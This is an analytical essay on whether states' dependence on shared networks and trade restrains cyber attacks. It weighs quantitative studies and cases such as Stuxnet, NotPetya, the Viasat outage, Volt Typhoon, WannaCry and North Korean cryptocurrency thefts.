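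If they are right, an attacker's own use of a network can protect it even during a war. But their data cover only one period of mobile offensive, the first six weeks of the invasion, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of mobile warfare from other unusual features of those weeks, such as Russian hopes of a quick victory. Deep inside Ukrainian territory, Russia may have caused fewer outages because its soldiers could not reach the equipment. The researchers also did not measure how much Russian units in each province used the network. Part of the restraint they describe is the familiar preference for spying.

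### Trade, export controls and espionage

The inequality in the previous section includes economic losses in the blowback, so states that trade a lot should have more reason for caution. Akoto (2021), in *International trade and cyber conflict*, found that more inter-industry trade, in which countries exchange different kinds of goods, such as oil for machinery, was associated with more state-sponsored cyber attacks. More intra-industry trade, in which they exchange similar goods, such as cars for cars, was associated with fewer. Each effect varied with that kind of trade's share of total trade.

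In Akoto's explanation, a country that imports products it cannot make has a reason to steal the designs, so this form of dependence raises the gain from hacking. His result for intra-industry trade fits entanglement better, but he attributes it to a shortage of valuable information. Two countries that already make the same things may have less to take from each other.

Akoto's later paper, *Who spies on whom?* (2024), makes that last explanation hard to accept. He found that countries whose products differ in complexity are less likely to spy on each other for economic gain. He reasons that stolen plans for a jet engine are worth little to a country that could not build one. Similar industries therefore seem to encourage economic espionage, while trade between similar industries seems to go with fewer attacks overall. Both findings can be true because two countries with similar industries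 need not trade much, and the studies did not count the same operations. Together, the findings do not establish whether economic ties generally restrain hackers.

Cutting those ties may well make matters worse, as Akoto argued in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* (2025). He expects China to respond to American restrictions by trying harder to steal what it can no longer buy. Yoo and Lee tested that expectation in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (2026). Their data covers 747,716 directed country-pair years between 2001 and 2020, so Chinese spying on the United States in 2010 and American spying on China in the same year are separate observations. They took the espionage incidents from version 2.0 of the rivalry dataset and the export restrictions from a global sanctions database.

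Countries do not impose sanctions at random, so Yoo and Lee used a two-stage method. The first stage predicts which countries will impose export sanctions on which others, using earlier sanctions, voting at the United Nations, trade dependence and levels of democracy. The second stage estimates the number of espionage incidents and includes the variation in sanctions that the first stage failed to predict, in case it reflects an unmeasured cause of both sanctions and espionage. In the main model, which uses 711,044 of the observations, a country under export sanctions carried out about 153 per cent more espionage incidents against the country that imposed them.

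The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 19 to 435 per cent for the effect of sanctions. Strategic rivalry had a far larger effect, multiplying the expected number of incidents by about 140. The method also requires factors that affect spying only through sanctions. Voting at the United Nations is a poor candidate because governments that regularly vote against each other probably have other reasons to spy on each other.

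Yoo and Lee's case studies show some of the difficulty. The sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017. China's theft of data on the F-35 fighter, reported in 2009, therefore counts as spying without sanctions, although Washington had tightened its export rules for China in 2007. North Korea fits the argument better. It was under some form of export sanctions throughout the period, but its espionage rose sharply in 2013, the year the United Nations tightened controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, spoke that year of the need to "break through the blockade".

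Despite these weaknesses, the result resembles Japan's reaction to the American embargo in 1941. But Yoo and Lee measured theft, and sanctions could increase theft without making anyone more willing to destroy a shared network.

### Why data routes follow alliances

Oppenheimer asked the reverse question, whether the prospect of conflict changes how much countries depend on each other's networks. He used monthly records of which networks exchange data directly, covering more than 70,000 networks from January 2010 to December 2017. He matched each network to the country where it operates and counted the direct agreements between each pair of 173 countries. The total grew from 61,632 to 217,618, though most pairs never had a direct agreement.

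To measure expectations of conflict he used military treaties, including alliances and non-aggression pacts, on the grounds that such treaties make war between the signatories less likely. Over the eight years, new treaties affected 640 of 29,070 directed country pairs. He then estimated a gravity model, a standard tool in the study of trade, which in simplified form is

expected agreements = exp(β × T + a + b + c)

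T is 1 if a new treaty is in force between the two countries that month and 0 otherwise. The terms a and b account for everything that affects either country's connections that month, such as a jump in its number of Internet users. The term c accounts for everything permanent about the pair, such as distance or a common language. β then measures how much the number of agreements between the same two countries changes with a treaty. Oppenheimer estimated β at about 0.46. Since exp(0.46) is about 1.58, a treaty was associated with about 58 per cent more direct agreements, or about sixteen for a pair that would otherwise have ten. Controlling for trade agreements and World Trade Organization membership barely changed the estimate.

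Governments seldom order these connections and usually exempt them from sanctions, so Oppenheimer had to explain why companies' choices would follow military treaties. He argues that companies avoid likely enemies because hostile traffic tends to arrive through directly connected networks. When relations between two countries get worse, government hackers and patriotic amateurs on both sides start attacking, which harms the networks that carry the attacks as well as the targets. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected 75,000 machines within ten minutes and shut down Internet services in South Korea for hours.

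Network operators have disconnected dangerous partners. In 2008 two large carriers cut off McColo, a hosting company that served criminal gangs, and spam worldwide fell by 70 per cent. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American carriers Cogent and Lumen disconnected Russian clients. Cogent said it did not want its routes "used for outbound cyberattack or disinformation". Lumen cited a greater risk of action by the Russian state.

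Oppenheimer tested two ways governments might be behind the pattern. They might build cables to their allies, so he repeated the analysis for the 9,422 pairs that already had cables, a common border or exchange points in 2010. The effect was almost identical. Governments might also give orders to the networks they own, which should make the increase larger for agreements involving a state-owned network. But the increase for those agreements was 48 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the overall figure.

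The second test is weaker than it looks because governments can also pressure private companies. A treaty may also come with a general improvement in relations, including business visits and investment, that the controls miss. Oppenheimer observed companies adding connections after countries became friendlier. He interprets this as companies avoiding likely enemies for fear of attack, and he supports this with examples such as Cogent, but he had no reliable data on attacks to test it directly. The data also shows only whether two networks are connected, so a minor link counts as much as one that carries a large part of a country's traffic. The basic finding that military relations and data routes change together is still solid, even though hardly any government plans it.

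### The problem of reverse causation

Oppenheimer's result makes it harder to show that dependence prevents attacks. If countries with many direct connections rarely attack each other, dependence may have restrained them, or companies may have built connections where they expected peace and avoided places where they expected trouble. In the second case, the expectation of conflict would have reduced dependence, rather than dependence reducing conflict as the theory says.

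A made-up example shows how large the illusion can be. It has 100 friendly pairs of countries and 100 hostile pairs, and connections restrain none of them. Five per cent of the friendly pairs and 30 per cent of the hostile pairs have a serious cyber attack, however well connected they are. Companies prefer safe partners, so 80 of the friendly pairs have many connections, but only 20 of the hostile pairs do.

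| | Many connections | Few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly pairs | 80 pairs, 4 with an attack | 20 pairs, 1 with an attack |
| Hostile pairs | 20 pairs, 6 with an attack | 80 pairs, 24 with an attack |
| All pairs | 100 pairs, 10 with an attack | 100 pairs, 25 with an attack |

In this invented example, poorly connected pairs have two and a half times as many attacks, but connections did nothing to cause the difference. Comparing friendly pairs only with friendly ones, and hostile pairs only with hostile ones, would show this. That is hard to do with real data, because companies may know things about a relationship that no dataset records. Studying only rivals helps, but rivalries also differ in how dangerous they are.

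Trade restrictions raise a similar problem, because they may be a response to spying as well as a cause of it. According to Akoto, the former US trade representative Katherine Tai defended tariffs on China partly as a way to stop Chinese cyber intrusions and theft. Yoo and Lee's method may not fully separate the two effects.

Dependence may still restrain attacks, even if companies also cut connections when they expect hostility. Connections do not always shrink when relations get worse. American and Chinese networks, for example, stayed well connected through years of growing hostility. A better test would look for changes in dependence that have nothing to do with politics. If an earthquake broke the main cables between two rivals and they attacked each other more until the repair, companies' expectations would be unlikely to explain the increase. However, such events are rare and usually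 short, and a government planning a major operation would probably not change its mind over a few weeks of slow traffic.

### What the data leaves out

Researchers can count only the operations that someone has discovered and made public. Farrell (2013), in *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk?*, noted that the most interesting ones may never become public, such as an attack that creates a critical weakness in a rival's systems for use in a war that then never happens. Rivals could do a lot of this prepositioning and still appear peaceful in the data.

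The missing operations are probably not a random sample. In *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, Oppenheimer (2024) objects to the usual practice of ignoring them or assuming they resemble the reported ones. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A Tale of Two Cybers* that commercial security firms track only some threats and publish only some of what they track, with a preference for sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. Companies that have lost secrets often keep quiet to protect their share price.

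This could distort several of the results above. Highly connected countries tend to have more security firms looking for intruders, so some of the extra cyber conflict that Kostyuk and Gartzke found in those countries may reflect more detection. After a government imposes export controls, its agencies may look harder for spies from the country concerned and name them more readily, which would inflate Yoo and Lee's figure. The Valeriano and Maness dataset also misses operations that stayed secret, but a destructive attack is harder to hide than a theft, so the low number of severe attacks is probably more reliable than the count of espionage.

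That low number also makes the effect of entanglement hard to measure. Entanglement is supposed to prevent major attacks, and the dataset has no incident above level six. It has a few dozen degradation attacks spread over two decades and many pairs of rivals, which is too few for a researcher who also has to account for hostility, ability and fear of retaliation. The best evidence would be attacks that governments planned and then cancelled because of the likely damage at home, but these do not appear in the data.

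The studies also lack a direct measure of blowback. The main variables in the incident dataset cover the attacker, target, method, aim and severity, but not what the attacker lost. Researchers can therefore roughly estimate the total damage in the inequality, D, but not the attacker's share, s. They use trade, Internet access or network connections as substitutes, but a country can trade heavily with a rival and still have a weapon that damages only the rival's machines.

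## What state cyber operations did and avoided

Individual operations can fill some of the gaps in the statistics, and one of the most useful cases is an attack that never took place. Officials sometimes tell journalists what they discussed before an attack, and security companies can read the attacker's code afterwards. Either source may show whether the attacker expected to suffer some of the damage itself, and whether it cared.

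### The plan to freeze Iraqi bank accounts

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States planned a cyber attack to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts, so that he could not pay his troops or buy supplies. The plan never got approval (Markoff and Shanker, 2009, *U.S. Weighs Risks of Civilian Harm in Cyberwarfare*). Bush administration officials feared that the attack would cause financial havoc across the Middle East and Europe, and perhaps in the United States. A senior official who had worked at the Pentagon at the time said "we had the tools" and insisted that the attack would have worked.

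Concern about a shared system explains this decision better than fear of retaliation or lack of motive. Iraq had little means of hitting back, and the United States was about to invade it anyway. The administration was willing to attack Iraq's communications, though. In the first hours of the war, American forces blew up mobile phone towers, jammed signals and launched digital attacks on telephone networks. This temporarily disrupted telephone service in neighbouring countries that used the same mobile and satellite systems. The administration considered that damage acceptable, but it seems to have been unwilling to accept spillover into the world's banks.

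The American military had also seen one of its own attacks spill over by then. A former military researcher told Markoff and Shanker that an American attack on a Serbian telecommunications network in the late 1990s accidentally disrupted Intelsat, an international satellite system, for several days.

An earlier account, *Cyber War Against Iraq* (Smith, 2003), published a week before the invasion, gives a slightly different reason for dropping the bank plan. It reported that Iraq's banking network was linked to a financial network in France, and that planners worried the attack would bring down banks and cash machines in Europe. "We don't have many friends in Paris right now," an intelligence source told Smith. The source was worried about angering the French government, which is reputational harm rather than blowback. Markoff and Shanker do mention that the damage might reach the United States,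 but they list this last and as the least certain possibility.

On either account, the connection between Iraqi and Western banks stopped the attack. But if the concern was mainly for European banks, the same connection would not stop a government with no European allies to lose.

The plan was also fairly easy to give up because the United States expected to defeat Iraq with or without it. Some officers doubted that such attacks would work well. Smith quotes an unnamed official who complained that Iraq's military and civilian networks were so mixed up that planners could not easily reach one through the other. That complaint was about telephones and the Internet, but it gives some reason to doubt the Pentagon official's confidence about the banks. Both articles depend on anonymous sources, and they disagree about who rejected the plan. Smith says military planners did, while Markoff and Shanker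 say the administration never approved it.

Other plans failed for reasons similar to those that stopped the bank plan. In 2009 a senior officer told Markoff and Shanker that the military had held back from several planned operations because it worried about indirect effects and the laws of war, and described the military as in some ways "self-deterred". John Arquilla, a strategist at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought that planners were too cautious and that policy makers worried far more about collateral damage from computers than from bombs.

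Narrower attacks met less resistance. *The Cyberwar Plan* (Harris, 2009) reports that in May 2007 President Bush ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to attack the phones and computers that Iraqi insurgents were using to plan roadside bombings. An attack on a few insurgents' phones could do very little harm to banks that others relied on.

### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel took a larger risk with Stuxnet, the worm they built to break centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's computers were not connected to the Internet, so the worm had to copy itself between machines, through local networks and USB sticks, until it reached a computer that engineers used to program the plant's control equipment. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the control room received readings that looked normal.

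Symantec's 2011 *Stuxnet Dossier* describes several limits in the worm's code. The worm checked for a specific industrial control system before it tampered with anything. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. The later versions were programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

These limits did not keep the worm in Iran. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 40 per cent of them outside Iran, and had seen infected addresses in more than 155 countries. The designers made the worm more contagious over time. An early version could spread only through the project files of Siemens engineering software, while later versions also used flaws in Windows. Symantec thinks the attackers may have considered the extra infections necessary to reach their target. They apparently gave up some control over the worm to improve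 their chances.

Stuxnet also spread back to the United States. AFP's *Chevron says hit by Stuxnet virus in 2010* (2012) reports that Chevron found the worm on its network but suffered no damage. SecurityWeek quoted a Chevron manager as saying, "I don't think the U.S. government even realized how far it had spread." The worm's return did almost no damage because its destructive code had no target on Chevron's machines. A worm can therefore spread around the world with little blowback for its makers.

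The attackers had reasons for the limits other than concern for computers elsewhere. The sabotage could only work if the worm recognised the right equipment, and a worm that copies itself less often is harder to find. Secrecy clearly mattered to the designers, since they faked the control room's readings.

The discussions in the White House are better evidence. Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) describes a meeting in the summer of 2010, after a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz. According to officials who were there, President Obama feared that it could do damage outside the plant and got hedged answers to his questions. He said he did not think they had enough information, but he ordered the attacks to continue. In an interview a few days after the article came out, summarised in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats*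 (2012), Sanger instead said that security officials had told Obama the code could not damage computers elsewhere.

If Obama's officials hedged their answers, he knowingly accepted some risk to other people's computers, possibly including American ones, but if they ruled out damage, he had no blowback to weigh. In both versions he asked about outside damage before deciding, so he at least saw it as a possible reason to stop.

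Sanger adds that another version of the worm brought down almost 1,000 centrifuges within a week of the meeting. That does not fit well with an earlier estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, which dated the replacement of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010 in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). Either there were two rounds of losses or Sanger's sources had the order of events wrong. His account of the decision may still be right, but it relies on the memories of anonymous participants.

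Obama had much more to gain from Stuxnet than Bush had from freezing Iraqi bank accounts. He told aides that if the programme failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, and Israel might bomb Iran and start a regional war. According to Sanger, his main worry about using such weapons was that other countries, terrorists or hackers would use the American example to justify their own attacks. The United States depended on computers more than any other country, so it was the most vulnerable to imitators. This risk comes from dependence, but it is closer to fear of retaliation than to entanglement, because the United States would be harmed only if someone else decided to attack.

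### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but the damage was permanent. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military, described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine and called it "reckless and indiscriminate". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names the officers, all from one unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia has denied responsibility.

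The NotPetya attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program whose updates they had tampered with. The malware then spread by itself, and many multinational companies were exposed because their Ukrainian offices were connected to the rest of their networks. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project that tracks cyber incidents, lists the Danish shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the food producer Mondelēz among the victims, and gives the White House's estimate of more than 10 billion dollars in damage. A Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week.

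The victims also included Russian companies, among them the state-controlled oil producer Rosneft and the state-controlled bank Sberbank. The evidence for some other Russian victims is poor. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* traces the list of Russian victims to a suspicious blog comment, although other sources confirm several of the names.

In 2026 Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, estimated for the Irregular Warfare Initiative how much Russia had lost. Maersk and Merck had lost between 0.65 and 1 per cent of a year's revenue. The same percentages of Rosneft's and Sberbank's revenue would be 880 million to 1.4 billion dollars. But neither company had to stop its main business, so he counted only a fifth of the lower figure, about 180 million. He then added 65 million for an estimated 18 other victims, for a total of 245 million.

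Johansmeyer admits that the choice of a fifth is arbitrary, but even a rough figure is useful because there is usually none for the attacker's share of the damage. In the inequality, s would be about 2.5 per cent. The loss was about 0.016 per cent of Russia's annual output, which he concludes was too small to change Russia's strategic calculations.

But Russia's loss was large compared with Ukraine's. Johansmeyer puts Ukraine's losses at up to 560 million dollars, so Russia lost about 44 cents for every dollar Ukraine lost. To test his estimate of Russia's losses, he tripled it to 735 million dollars, which is more than Ukraine lost. He finds that figure hard to believe because it would leave too little of Russia's reported cyber losses that year for WannaCry and another outbreak. On his main estimate, at least nine-tenths of the damage fell on countries outside the conflict.

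There is no account of a Russian meeting like the one in Obama's Situation Room. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the Kremlin believed the code would affect only Ukrainian businesses and government agencies, which is plausible but inferred from how the attack turned out. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) reports that the tampered version of M.E.Doc could read the number that identifies each organisation doing business in Ukraine. The attackers could therefore have seen which companies were running it, including foreign ones, and chosen where to begin. But choosing the first victims carefully would not have been enough to contain the attack, because NotPetya had nothing like Stuxnet's check for a particular target once it started to spread.

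Either the people in charge failed to foresee the blowback or they foresaw it and did not mind. The second possibility makes some sense, because a little blowback can help an attacker. Fortune (2018) reports that when Ukraine accused Russia, Moscow pointed out that Russian computers had been hit too. Damage at home made the denial more believable, which lowers the expected harm from retaliation and lost reputation. In a secret operation, that benefit can partly offset the damage from the blowback.

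The same hackers may have hit Russia again four months later. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky linked them to Bad Rabbit, which struck Russian news organisations, the Kyiv metro and Odesa airport. If Kaspersky was right, the hackers had learned very little from the losses NotPetya caused. The Justice Department's summary of its charges does not mention Bad Rabbit, but it does list later attacks by the same unit, such as the one on the 2018 Winter Olympics, and these had specific targets.

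### Viasat and the networks Russia left running

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyber attack shut down large parts of KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military relied heavily on the network, as did many customers elsewhere in Europe. The attack cut off thousands of wind turbines in Germany, which the German government called "cyber collateral damage". *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion* reports that the attack had no further effect on Germany's critical infrastructure.

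Western governments blamed Russia for the outage of the KA-SAT satellite network. Ukrainians and Germans shared the network, but Russia hardly depended on it and has no known losses from the outage. The damage in Germany could therefore have restrained Russia only if it feared how Germany and its allies would respond. Russia was about to face sanctions and a hostile NATO over its invasion of Ukraine anyway, so broken connections to some wind turbines probably added little to the response it expected.

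Russia attacked some of Ukraine's ordinary Internet and telephone networks but left most running, although its hackers had been inside Ukrainian systems for years. Russian forces used these networks to communicate on the battlefield, navigate and spy. Russia also expected to win quickly, and would then have had to pay for repairs.

In its war against Ukraine, Russia attacked a satellite network that it hardly used and mostly spared ground networks that its own soldiers used. This is a good comparison because the attacker, the victim and the war were the same in both cases. The threat of retaliation cannot explain the difference, since Ukraine was already fighting back as hard as it could.

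Technical difficulty might explain it, however. Ukraine's Internet has many providers, and several fibre lines often cover the same area, so an attacker would have to break a lot of equipment to take it down. A satellite network is an easier target. Moscow also expected a short war and may not have prepared many attacks. Some networks that Russia might have used were also attacked. On 28 March 2022 a cyber attack reduced the connectivity of Ukrtelecom, a national provider, to 13 per cent of its pre-war level, though the company soon restored service.

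The Viasat attack and the restraint on the ground both suited an army that wanted to stop its enemy from communicating while continuing to communicate itself. Russia's dependence on a network gave it a reason to spare that network but not others.

### Spying through shared systems

Spies have used shared infrastructure far more than saboteurs have. In 2020 Russian hackers hid code in an update for network management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. Thousands of customers, including American government agencies, installed the update. The hackers searched the networks of a much smaller number and left the rest alone. The US government blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

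SolarWinds and NotPetya both began with a tampered update from a trusted supplier. The SVR could have tried to destroy data on thousands of networks, as the GRU had done three years earlier. Russia's overall dependence on the Internet and foreign trade changed too little between 2017 and 2020 to explain why it didn't. A simpler explanation is that the two agencies had different jobs. The SVR wanted secrets, and destroying the networks would have ended its access to them.

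The same explanation works for Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone companies to spy on communications. They needed the telephone network to keep working so that people would keep using it for conversations worth intercepting. In a loose sense, China depended on that network. But this dependence is hard to distinguish from a simple preference for spying, and it lasts only while the secrets are worth more to China than disruption would be.

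SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon are therefore weak evidence for entanglement, even though both involved systems that many countries share.

### Waiting inside the power grid

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, is more worrying. It broke into American organisations that provide power, water, transport and communications, where there was often little worth stealing. American agencies concluded that it was securing access in advance so that China could disrupt these services in a conflict, for example over Taiwan. China denies involvement.

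Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, count Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon among the campaigns that have made cyber threats a higher priority for Western governments. They also note that no catastrophic nationwide cyber attack has happened, and they warn against both vague scaremongering and complacency.

Volt Typhoon has not switched anything off, but this shows restraint only if the group could cause serious damage. Access to a power company's office computers is not the same as control of its power stations, and a successful intrusion does not guarantee that a later attack will work. Even if the group has that ability, China's government has had no strong reason to use it, because China is not at war with the United States.

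Volt Typhoon's prepositioning is compatible with restraint in peacetime, but it counts against the idea that dependence would prevent an attack on American infrastructure in a war. If the Chinese government believed that wrecking this infrastructure would always do China more harm than good, it would have little use for hidden access to it. Preparing such an attack makes sense if the government expects a war over Taiwan to end most of its trade with the United States anyway.

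Earlier reports had described Russian and Chinese code in the American grid. Nye asked whether the attackers had meant the Americans to find it, as a reminder of what they could do, since hackers that skilled can usually hide better when they want to. If so, prepositioning is a threat of retaliation, and any calm that follows comes from fear rather than dependence.

The United States also made such preparations. Under a plan called Nitro Zeus, it prepared to disable Iran's air defences, communications and key parts of its power grid if the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme led to war. The planning involved thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars, and the Americans placed electronic implants in Iranian networks in advance, according to UNIAN's *U.S. had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, which summarises a New York Times report. The implants could also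 monitor activity in Iran, according to SC Magazine's *U.S. drew up scenarios for Iran cyberattack in case of military aggression*, so the same access could be used for both spying and sabotage.

The United States shelved Nitro Zeus after Iran and six other countries carried out their 2015 nuclear agreement, reportedly because the likely cause of war had gone away. The American economy hardly depended on Iran's, but an outsider who knew only about the implants could have mistaken the quiet that followed for restraint based on dependence. Volt Typhoon's access might also be lying unused for a reason other than dependence.

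### Operations in 2025 and 2026

Russia kept attacking Ukrainian computers during the war. In April 2025 Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya, used two data-wiping programs against a Ukrainian university. It later used several others against the government and the energy, logistics and grain sectors, according to Expert Insights' *Russian Hackers Impersonate ESET In Phishing Attacks Targeting Ukraine*, which draws on ESET's research. ESET considered these attacks purely destructive.

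Grain exports earn Ukraine much of its foreign income, so an attack on grain companies weakens its war economy. It might also help Russian sellers, since Russia exports grain too. The reported victims were Ukrainian, and the damage did not spread worldwide as it did in 2017. Russia chose systems whose failure would hurt Ukraine without hurting Russia much, as the theory predicts when an attacker can avoid blowback.

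It is less clear whether Sandworm had learned from NotPetya. Other destructive software used before the 2022 invasion also stayed largely inside Ukraine, including WhisperGate, which corrupted files at Ukrainian government agencies until Microsoft discovered it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* accuses GRU members of attacking Ukraine before the invasion. A planner who remembered Rosneft's infected computers or the American charges would have preferred such contained attacks, as would one who had noticed that wrecking Maersk's computers did nothing for Russia in Ukraine.

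Hackers can also contain an operation by checking each victim first. ESET's *Belarus-aligned FrostyNeighbor attacks Ukrainian government, again* (2026) describes a spying campaign, begun in March 2026, where the attackers' server examined each victim before sending the main program. This gives them much more control than NotPetya's creators had. But it also makes it harder for security researchers to get a copy of the program, so spies would have reason to do it even if they didn't care about containing the operation.

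American policy has become less cautious since the officer complained of self-deterrence in 2009. In May 2025 Emily Goldman, a senior cyber strategist at the NSA, told a NATO conference that the United States wanted to act before its opponents did and limit their options. Hurel and Mott interpret the speech as a move away from "restraint". The American economy did not become less dependent on the Internet over that period, so dependence alone cannot explain the earlier caution. Better targeting may have reduced the expected blowback, or officials may have decided that doing nothing was more harmful.

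### Where dependence explains the most

The plan to freeze Iraqi bank accounts is the clearest case in which dependence changed a decision, and Russia's sparing of some networks in Ukraine is probably the second clearest. In both cases the people in charge could see how the damage would spread, because American planners knew of a link between Iraqi banks and France, and Russian commanders knew which networks their own soldiers were using. The creators of NotPetya either had no such obvious warning or ignored the warning they had. For dependence to restrain an attack, a planner has to know about a particular connection to a system that matters, since a general awareness that everyone shares the Internet does not seem to stop many attacks.

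The expected gain from an attack also matters. The United States depended heavily on computers in both 2003 and 2010. In 2003 it gave up the bank plan, which it could do without, but in 2010 it continued with Stuxnet after the worm had escaped, because Obama believed the alternative might be war.

Most of the other cases have a simpler explanation than dependence. A preference for spying explains SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon, and the absence of war and fear of retaliation may explain Volt Typhoon's inactivity. Russia had little stake in KA-SAT, so its attack there does not contradict the theory that mutual dependence restrains attacks, but it shows how little protection a network has when only one side uses it. NotPetya is the most damaging case for the theory, because the attacker's own large, well-connected economy suffered real losses, and that exposure did not prevent the attack.

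These judgements rely disproportionately on evidence about the United States, because American officials talk to reporters and both detailed accounts of a decision come from Washington. Russian or Chinese leaders may have cancelled attacks for fear of blowback without outsiders hearing of it, or approved attacks without discussing blowback at all.

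## Attackers with much and with little to lose

If dependence on shared systems holds attackers back, those who depend on them least should attack most freely. Nye quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who feared "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose" but did not expect catastrophic damage from a competitor like China. Nye likewise expects entanglement to have little effect on North Korea, which has few links to the world economy.

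North Korea alone is a poor test of this prediction, because it also has little to lose from punishment. In December 2017, Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed it for the WannaCry attack. Asked about consequences, he said Trump had already used almost every lever "short of starving the people of North Korea to death" (White House, *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack*, 2017). Both the expected retaliation and the blowback in the inequality are small, so an attack by North Korea does not show which of them mattered. Criminals, saboteurs and states trying to cut their own dependence are useful comparisons, because their stakes differ from North Korea's.

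### WannaCry

The attack Bossert was discussing began on Friday 12 May 2017. A program called WannaCry locked the files on Windows computers and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to release them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed, so it mostly hit computers whose owners had not installed the fix. The attack method had leaked from the NSA. Fortune (2017) reports that WannaCry hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries.

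The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined WannaCry's effect on English hospitals in its *Investigation* (2017). The attackers had not singled out the health service, but the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts. It locked devices at only 34 of them. Most of the other disrupted trusts had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

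Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address, and it went ahead only if nothing answered. That evening a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address, and the program stopped locking computers. Outsiders do not know whether its developers meant the check as a way to stop the attack or to hide the program from analysts. If they meant it to stop the attack, they could have registered the address themselves that morning but didn't.

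The motive is also disputed. Bossert thought the attackers wanted havoc, because paying the ransom did not unlock the files and word of that soon stopped people from paying. The NSA reportedly called the campaign an attempt to raise money for the regime, according to the security company Recorded Future. Soon after the attack, the company's researchers had suggested that it was a targeted operation that got out of hand. WannaCry used three Bitcoin addresses worldwide, and the researchers pointed out in IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'* that a well-planned campaign gives every victim a separate one.

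With only three payment addresses, the attackers could hardly tell who had paid, so their failure to unlock computers may have been incompetence, which weakens Bossert's argument. The worm seems at least as likely to have been a moneymaking tool that was unfinished or escaped by accident as a deliberate attempt to cause havoc. If it escaped, that is evidence of poor control but little evidence of how North Korea weighs its own losses.

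WannaCry damaged some countries that North Korea depends on. China and Russia, North Korea's closest partners, carry its Internet traffic and were among the worst affected. Talmadge (2017), in *Experts question North Korea role in WannaCry cyberattack*, reports that some specialists doubted North Korea's involvement for this reason. By the following Friday the attackers had collected only 91,000 dollars, which seemed too little to justify hurting two allies. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan nevertheless blamed North Korea, and American prosecutors announced charges in September 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

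If they are right, dependence on China and Russia did not prevent the attack. North Korea may not have foreseen where the worm would go, because its spread depended on which computers lacked the fix. It may also have expected its partners to tolerate the damage. North Korea can't have worried much about direct damage at home. Most North Koreans have no access to the outside world, and even the few with phones or computers can use only a censored domestic network, according to Yeung (2026), in *How North Korea built the world's best army of hackers*.

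### What North Korea earns online

North Korea's government keeps its people off the Internet but now makes a great deal of money from it. In 2016, hackers linked to the government stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. North Korea then turned to cryptocurrency and stole an estimated $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, according to a letter by US senators Warren and Reed.

In February 2025, North Korea's hackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. They altered the code of a wallet service that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The altered code targeted only Bybit's money, not that of the service's other customers.

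The record lasted until 29 October 2026, when hackers took more than 6 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, Newsweek). TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing stolen cryptocurrency, estimates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) that 6.36 billion dollars left Binance's wallets, most of it in about 20 minutes. It counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, and attributes 85 per cent of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks worldwide in 2026 to North Korea, up from 7 per cent in 2020.

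Remote work brings in more money. North Korean programmers use false identities to get jobs at foreign companies, often with the help of people abroad who keep company laptops switched on at local addresses. The programmers work from North Korea, China or elsewhere and pass most of their wages to the state.

This income depends on the Internet in other countries. The thieves need working exchanges, networks that will process their transfers and buyers for what they have stolen. After the Binance theft, they spent days moving the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). A remote worker needs an employer that can hold video calls and pay salaries. A long breakdown of international networks would stop both kinds of income, even if North Korea's own computers kept working.

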